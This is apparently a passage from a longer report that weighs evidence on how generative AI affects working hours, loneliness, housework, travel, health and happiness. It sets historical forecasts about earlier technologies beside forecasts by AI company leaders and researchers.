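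The exposure measure probably also captures other differences between jobs. Over the whole period from 2004, which began long before ChatGPT, people in occupations with more exposure to AI in general worked about 2.25 hours a week more than others. About half of that gap remained when Jiang and colleagues looked at changes within the same occupation. They used detailed controls for industry, state and date, and left out technology companies, but one year after the release is a short period in which to separate ChatGPT's effect from other changes in office work.

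The Korean and American results need not contradict each other. Suh and Oh counted hours of active work among people who used AI, while Jiang and colleagues counted time on the job among everyone in an exposed occupation. A person could stay at work later and still take more breaks. Neither study gives much support to the idea that AI has noticeably shortened the working week. The most favourable estimate is a reduction of about half an hour a week for the average worker in Korea, where AI use at work is roughly twice as common as in the United States.

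### Loneliness, mood and satisfaction

Early warnings that people will confide in chatbots and neglect their friends are much like those about the home internet in the 1990s. Wang and colleagues found that students who used chatbots more often for company or emotional support had more symptoms of depression, with a correlation of 0.19. That explains about 3.5 percent of the differences in symptoms between students, and it is close to the roughly 0.2 that Twenge and Haidt reported for girls and social media. Students who used chatbots for practical purposes were not more depressed and had slightly better grades, though they were slightly more socially anxious.

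Only about 15 of the 222 students often used chatbots for emotional support, and the researchers surveyed everyone once. Students may turn to chatbots because they are depressed. The researchers also scanned the students' brains and found that those who used chatbots more for support had less grey matter in areas involved in emotion. With a single scan, they could not tell whether that difference came before or after the chatbot use.

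A 2025 randomised experiment by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI gives stronger evidence on some of these questions. In it, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly chose whether each person typed or spoke, and whether their conversations were personal. At first, people who spoke to ChatGPT seemed less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed, but this advantage shrank with heavy use. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent.

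In every version, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the lottery did not determine how much they used it, so this finding has the same weakness as the first HomeNet study. The experiment also had no group asked to go without a chatbot, so it can compare kinds of chatbot but can't show whether having one makes people lonelier than having none.

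Shorter experiments have been more favourable. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The relief continued over a week of use. People also underestimated how much it would help, the reverse of the assistant professors' mistake about tenure, which suggests that people do not always exaggerate how a change will make them feel. But a better mood after a conversation may not predict much about a person's friendships a year later.

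These studies did not measure life satisfaction, but Suh and Oh asked about satisfaction with work, on a scale from −5 (much less satisfied) to 5. Someone who saved 10 percent of their working time reported a change about 0.4 points better than someone who saved none, even if both produced the same amount. For the average user, who saved 3.8 percent, the difference was about 0.15 points. Because each person reported both the time saved and the satisfaction, general enthusiasm for AI could explain some of the link.

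Any effect of generative AI on national happiness would so far be very hard to detect in the usual surveys. If a third of Americans use AI and each gains as much happiness as people gained by leaving Facebook for six weeks, the national average would rise by only about 0.04 points on the 0-to-10 ladder.

### The latest time diaries

The 2025 American Time Use Survey covers a year in which about a third of adults had used ChatGPT. The table compares its results, in average minutes per day, with Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2021 in the first four rows and with the bureau's *Time spent in leisure and sports activities, 2022* (2023) in the last two.

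| Activity | Before ChatGPT | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 537 | 542 | +5 |
| Leisure and sport, all kinds | 316 | 310 | −7 |
| Household activities | 117 | 119 | +2 |
| Work, employed people only | 315 | 301 | −14 |
| Socialising | 34 | 35 | +1 |
| Games and computer use for leisure | 34 | 37 | +3 |

(Changes may differ slightly from the columns because of rounding.)

Household work and socialising barely changed, and total leisure fell slightly. The fall in paid work is the only change in the table that fits forecasts of shorter hours, but it is too large to attribute to AI. If AI saved American workers the same share of their working time as Korean workers, 1.4 percent, paid work would have fallen by about 4 minutes a day rather than 14, and Americans use AI at work only about half as much as Koreans. The 2021 starting point was also unusual because the pandemic was still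 affecting work and leisure.

Small changes in the table could also be chance. If daily leisure has a standard deviation of four hours, about 6,100 interviews a year would leave each year's average uncertain by about 3 minutes, and two years would have to differ by 8 or 9 minutes before the change was clearly real. Current studies of AI suggest a smaller gain in free time than that, so it would not stand out.

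The diaries would also miss much of what people do with AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe would probably record the time as cooking, and a pupil who asks it to explain an equation would probably put down homework. Someone who finishes a report early and reads the news at their desk may well record the whole afternoon as work. The diaries are good evidence against a large change in how people divide their day, but not against a change in how they do things, which is the kind Anderson and Stoneman thought the internet had brought.

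The evidence for that second kind of change is stronger. Blank and colleagues found that the share of browsing time spent on search engines fell by about 18 percentage points among households that adopted ChatGPT, although that estimate comes from the same uncertain method as their others. Other studies they cite found that people made fewer Google searches for information after adopting AI, and that Wikipedia articles lost more readers if a chatbot could easily produce something similar. Visits to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, also fell. A time diary would not show that a programmer now gets answers from a chatbot instead of waiting for a stranger's reply, because it would record the time as work in both cases.

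## How far the record carries over to advanced AI

The studies since 2022 measure AI that people mostly use for advice, searching and writing. The boldest forecasts concern far more capable systems, and nobody can check them yet. One way to judge them is to expect forecasters to make similar mistakes about AI as they made about electricity, the car, television and the internet. Those technologies are a fairly good guide to how quickly people change their habits, but a poor guide to what would happen if machines did most paid work, because none of them did that.

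### What the heads of AI companies expect

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the most detailed forecast, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024. He assumes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and runs in millions of copies. He guesses that it would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Medicine could then prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths by 95 percent or more, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to 150. He thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, so the 5 to 10 years would end in the 2030s at the earliest.

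Amodei is vaguer about everyday life. He thinks people find meaning mostly in relationships and will keep enjoying activities that AI does better than they do. He expects people to still have some useful work at first, but thinks the present economy will eventually stop making sense.

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "in the most important ways, the 2030s may not be wildly different," because people would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He also expected whole classes of jobs to disappear. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that life in 1000 BC would also count as not wildly different by this standard. Almost any future would therefore fit Altman's forecast of continuity, which gives no indication of whether a parent in 2035 will still cook dinner or go out to work.

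Predictions about AI made in 2026 conflict, especially about work. In January Dario Amodei wrote that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years (Axios, 2026, *Behind the Curtain*). By May he was changing that account (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). In September Elon Musk told a G20 meeting that within a decade there would be more than a billion humanoid robots, each producing as much as five people. He had already predicted that work would become optional, like playing sport (money.ro, *Musk*). Two weeks after the G20 meeting, he argued at the White House that AI would transform jobs and increase demand for human labour (Hilotin, 2026, *Elon Musk*).

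Altman does not expect AI to shorten the working week. *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to ...* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that he said in July that people had long heard promises of a four-hour week and that he didn't expect AI to deliver it. In a podcast released on 6 December, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he predicted nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold, but could not say how soon they would come.

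### The case for using the old record

The main argument that the historical record carries over to advanced AI comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and distinguish between inventing new methods, building products from them, and adopting those products. They expect the largest effects to take decades, even if the methods improve quickly, because each stage has its own pace.

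In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a sequel, the two researchers add that making a product available doesn't mean people will use it. OpenAI could give hundreds of millions of people access to its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. Almost a year later, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. According to slides by Narayanan, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours were spent using it. From those figures, he estimates that AI raised output per hour by less than 1 percent. These estimates are from AI's first years as a mass product, and use has grown since.

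Medicine has similar delays. Even if AI could design a drug in a day, doctors would still need years to test it on patients. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept this but criticise people who end the discussion there. They ask which tests simulations could replace and which rules would have to change. They see the delay as partly a matter of choice, so past delays can't settle how long future ones will be. They also report that AI has improved fast on tasks whose results are easy to check, and that the gap between these and open-ended tasks is growing. For example, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. Much of daily life, such as bringing up a child, is closer to the open-ended kind.

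In 2021, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described year by year how AI would develop until 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but say his predictions about society mostly got even the direction wrong. Wise found the same difference in American predictions from before 1940, and Arb found it in three science fiction writers. Kokotajlo's critics chose this example, but he conceded the point himself.

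The second argument is that the day stays 24 hours long. A new activity must displace an old one, as television displaced some sleep, chores and visits, so AI cannot give people more time for everything. People also tend to find new uses for the time they save. Altman expects this too, writing that people will find "new things to want". This tendency, which Keynes underrated, is one reason people kept working when they could have lived as well as their grandparents on far fewer hours. In an August 2026 interview, Altman said that he had misjudged several things and that AI was not changing the world so fast, according to a Chinese account, 新浪网's *Sam Altman最新访谈：我在几件事上判断错了，AI改变世界没那么快* (2026).

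### The case against it

Earlier inventions left people's need to earn a living intact, and AI might not. The difference matters in the simple model of why higher pay barely shortened the week, where a worker with T waking hours, a wage w and a weight b on leisure chooses the same hours at any wage. Now add an income y that arrives each week without work, such as a public payment funded by AI companies' profits. The worker chooses hours h to maximise

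log(w × h + y) + b × log(T − h)

and the best choice is

h = (T − b × y ÷ w) ÷ (1 + b)

With 112 waking hours and b at 1.33, a worker with no such income chooses 48 hours, however high the wage. If y is worth 42 hours' pay, the worker chooses 24 hours, and if it is worth 84 hours' pay, the worker chooses not to work. The washing machine and the assembly line mostly raised w. AI that does people's jobs could raise y and lower w, and either change would shorten the week. People would choose that shorter week only if somebody paid the income. Amodei mentions a universal basic income as part of a possible answer, but no country has agreed to fund one at that level. Without it, people would work fewer hours because they had lost their jobs, and few would count that as the leisure forecasters promised.

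AI has also spread faster than most earlier technologies, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, which compares it with household technologies from electricity to the internet two years after ChatGPT's release. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such comparisons count people who try a product, and data on the hours people spend with AI support their objection. Amodei replies, in Ojha's summary, *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, that slow adoption only delays the effect on jobs, because new firms with few employees will replace established firms that hesitate. That could happen even if nobody in the old firms changed their habits. The reply is much weaker for life at home, because families don't face competitors that could replace them.

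Forecasts of what AI can do have also been too low, as Todd's scoring showed, but forecasts of its early economic effects have not. Past underestimates of capability are therefore a reason to expect stronger AI sooner, but they are weak evidence that forecasts of changes to daily life are too low.

The most radical objection is that history is no longer a reliable guide. 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), a Chinese account of the December podcast, reports Altman making this argument on the grounds that AI has sped up discovery so much. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, the pace of earlier inventions could be a poor guide to the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the limits lie in laws, institutions and habits, which a program can't remove by redesigning itself. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI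 learns to improve itself. They also make no forecast for the period after the one they describe, comparing themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution who could not have predicted electricity.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that change can come slowly and still differ in kind from anything before. This is the best of the objections because it is consistent with the evidence about adoption. Slow adoption affects when a change happens but doesn't limit how large it eventually becomes.

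### Are AI forecasts better made?

Karnofsky argues that forecasts about advanced AI deserve more trust than those of past futurists because people have worked harder on them. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein mostly guessed, with little reasoning and no probabilities. Modern forecasters have surveyed hundreds of AI researchers and spent thousands of hours on single reports that weigh arguments for and against. Many have practised assigning accurate probabilities to their beliefs. Karnofsky adds that even if AI forecasts are only as good as the older ones, being right about half the time would be enough reason to take seriously the possibility that this century will be transformed.

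The methods probably help predict when AI will be able to do certain things. Fortune (2026) reports that Kurzweil forecast in 2005 that AI would reach human level around 2029, though many of his other predictions failed. If advanced AI arrives as Karnofsky expects, he thinks Kurzweil will look broadly prescient, though a little early. But few of these surveys and reports cover how long people will spend cooking or whether they will see their friends. Kahn and Wiener were also hardworking professionals, and under half of their 100 innovations arrived by 2000. Better methods are a good reason to trust current dates for AI capabilities more than Asimov's dates, but a much weaker reason to trust forecasts of family life in 2040.

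### Six earlier forecasts

The table sets one forecast for each of the five main technologies, and one for machines in general, beside what researchers later measured.

| Technology | Forecast | Measured result | Realised share | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home appliances | 18.5 fewer hours of housework a week for a family of four (1920) | Town housewives' routine housework fell by 7.8 hours by 1965 | 0.42 | Too much change |
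| Car | Faster travel would reduce the "daily tax of time" (1901) | People still travel for a little over an hour a day | about 0 | Too much change in time; people travelled further instead |
| Machines at work | A 15-hour week by 2030 (1930) | British men's other waking hours rose by 19.9% by 2011, against a forecast 51.8% | 0.38 | Too much change |
| Television | Families would have no time for it (1939) | Owners watched for about 10 hours a week in 1965 | about 10, if the forecast was one hour | Too little change |
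| Home computer | Much work done at home by 1998 (1982) | Under 5% of paid days before the pandemic, 26% in July 2026 | below 0.25, then 1.3, if "much" means one day in five | Too early |
| Smartphone | Yearly sales would rise by 355 million, from 170 million to 525 million in 2012 (2009) | Sales rose by about 510 million, to 680 million | 1.44 | Too little change |

Four of the six forecasts overstated the change, counting home working, which was far below the forecast level on the target date. Six cases are too few to show much. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true share of forecasts that overstate change runs from about 22 to 96 percent, which includes the possibility that forecasters usually expect too little change.

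Even that wide interval is valid only if the six cases are a random sample. All six involve technologies that caught on, and choosing other cases would change the count. The smartphone row is about sales, while every other row is about how people spend their time. Replacing it with the warning that phones have ruined a generation, which the evidence doesn't support, would raise the count of overstatements to five out of six, and the interval would run from 36 to more than 99 percent. Replacing the housework row with Edison's forecast of less drudgery would remove an overstatement.

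Scaling down every new forecast by the same factor would not reliably make it more accurate. Multiplying the forecasts in the table by 0.4, for example, would have improved those about housework, travel time and Keynes's working week, but worsened those about television and smartphones. For home working, it would have helped in 1998 and hurt in 2026. How past forecasts went wrong is more useful than their average error, because it shows which step in a new forecast to doubt.

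### A halved working week by 2040

Suppose somebody forecasts that AI will halve the full-time working week in rich countries by 2040, from about 40 hours to 20, and make people happier. Four steps must happen for the forecast to come true. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | What must happen by 2040 | Probability | All steps so far |
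|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI can do at least half of today's paid work | 70% | 70% |
| Adoption | Employers use it for that much work | 40% | 28% |
| Habits | Full-time weeks halve, instead of output rising or some people losing their jobs | 10% | 2.8% |
| Wellbeing | Average life satisfaction rises by at least 0.3 points out of 10 | 30% | 0.8% |

The first probability is high because forecasts of capability have mostly been too low. The second is lower because employers have only fourteen years to adapt, and home working took about forty years to reach one in five paid workdays.

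The third depends on how people have used higher productivity before. British output per hour rose about sevenfold between 1931 and 2011, while men's paid work fell from 48.1 to 35.4 hours a week, or about 10 percent for every doubling of output per hour. At that rate, halving the working week would take more than six doublings, or about an 80-fold rise in output per hour, which would require growth of about 37 percent a year until 2040. If output per hour merely doubled by then, a 40-hour week would shrink to about 36. This calculation assumes that higher productivity caused the whole fall in hours, so its true effect may have been even smaller.

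The fourth is below one half because people adapt to many changes, although retired people, who have the most free time, are among the most satisfied.

Disagreement about who will receive the money from AI affects this forecast more than disagreement about how capable AI will be. If capability were certain, the chance of a halved week would rise only from 2.8 to 4 percent. Someone who expects governments to pay everybody an income from AI might put the third step at 40 percent instead of 10, which would raise the chance to 11 percent.

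Multiplying the probabilities of a forecast's steps as if they were independent can also give too low a number if the steps tend to happen together. They would do so if very capable AI made adoption easy. Adding more steps makes almost any forecast look unlikely. A carelessly worded forecast that average working hours across all adults will halve could come true because half of workers lost their jobs, which would make many people miserable.

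### Paid work

The record suggests that working hours will fall slowly and that jobs will change more than they disappear. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them, a prediction he has since withdrawn. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016.

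Amodei's account explains why such jobs last and how they could end. If AI does 90 percent of a job, each worker can produce ten times as much. The number of jobs then holds steady if customers want ten times as much, but falls by 70 percent if they want only three times as much. Once AI does the whole job, growth in demand creates work for people only where AI costs more than they do. Washing machines, cars and computers never came near that point across the whole economy, so the historical record is least useful there.

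### Housework

Appliances made each task quicker, but households responded by washing more clothes and raising their standards. Chatbots can plan a meal but not cook it, so they should have even less effect on hours of housework. Robots could be different, because a machine that did all the laundry unaided would easily replace labour, which is the condition for hours to fall in Ramey's model.

Household robots may be closer to the servants whom middle-class families employed in 1900, since a family with a cook did cook less. But the billion robots Musk forecasts would be only about one for every eight people, and factories might buy them first. Childcare is likely to change least, because parents have chosen to spend more time on it as other chores took less.

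### Company

Warnings that technology would reduce the time people spend together have held up better than most forecasts. Television owners made fewer visits, access to more channels in Java was associated with fewer social groups, and young Americans spend more time alone than they did before smartphones. AI could have a larger effect because a chatbot can take up time people might have spent with friends, as television did, and also do some of what friends do, such as respond to a complaint about work.

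Altman wrote that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care very much about machines. The growing use of AI companions, which Narayanan and Kapoor note took most observers by surprise, is already evidence against the claim about machines. In short experiments, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person. If the relief lasts, some people will have less reason to go out. That could hurt those who would otherwise have made friends and help those who would have had nobody. No study has yet followed people long enough to show which group is larger.

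### Health

Discounting forecasts because of the record of household gadgets is least justified for health. Cowan credits medicine with some of the largest reductions in housework. Amodei argues that new treatments, unlike many other inventions, usually reach patients once they exist, and taking a pill requires little change of habit. He also notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 in nine months, so trials can go faster when a treatment works very well.

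His numbers are still extremely ambitious. He writes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year and are on course to eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace they would fall by 87 percent in 100 years and take about 148 years to fall by 95 percent. A 95 percent fall in ten years would require a decline of 26 percent a year. His forecast of a 150-year lifespan is even more ambitious, since much of the last century's gain came from preventing deaths in childhood, and the next doubling would require slowing ageing. Kurzweil's forecast of rapidly lengthening lifespans has already failed badly. It is much safer to forecast that several common diseases will become rare than that people will stop growing old.

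### Travel

Faster transport has mostly led people to travel further, so self-driving cars probably won't save them much of the hour or so they spend travelling each day, and could lengthen it. If tiredness partly limits travel, passengers who can sleep or work might accept longer journeys and more distant homes. The clearest benefit would be fewer crash deaths. Kapoor and colleagues consider self-driving cars already safer than human drivers and cite resistance to the cars as an example of people protecting the status quo.

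The end of paid work would be more likely than any vehicle to change how long people travel each day. In one study, men with full-time jobs travelled for much longer than retired women. This suggests that the usual hour of daily travel depends partly on having to be somewhere, though age and sex explain some of the difference.

### Happiness

American happiness barely moved while appliances, cars and television spread, and people overestimate how much a single change will affect them. Altman himself describes people adapting when he writes that "wonders become routine". This evidence is strong reason to doubt forecasts that AI will make people much happier by giving them better products.

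Earlier technologies changed people's circumstances, which they could get used to, whereas the cure for depression in Amodei's forecast would change the condition that makes good circumstances hard to enjoy. He adds that the world might not look visibly different, so time diaries could miss the change. The national average life rating might also rise only a little. As an invented example, suppose that one person in ten has a mental illness that lowers their life rating by 2 points, and that AI helps to cure all of them. Each person cured would gain 2 points, but the average would rise by only 0.2 points, about a quarter of the fall among under-25s in four English-speaking countries since 2006–2010.
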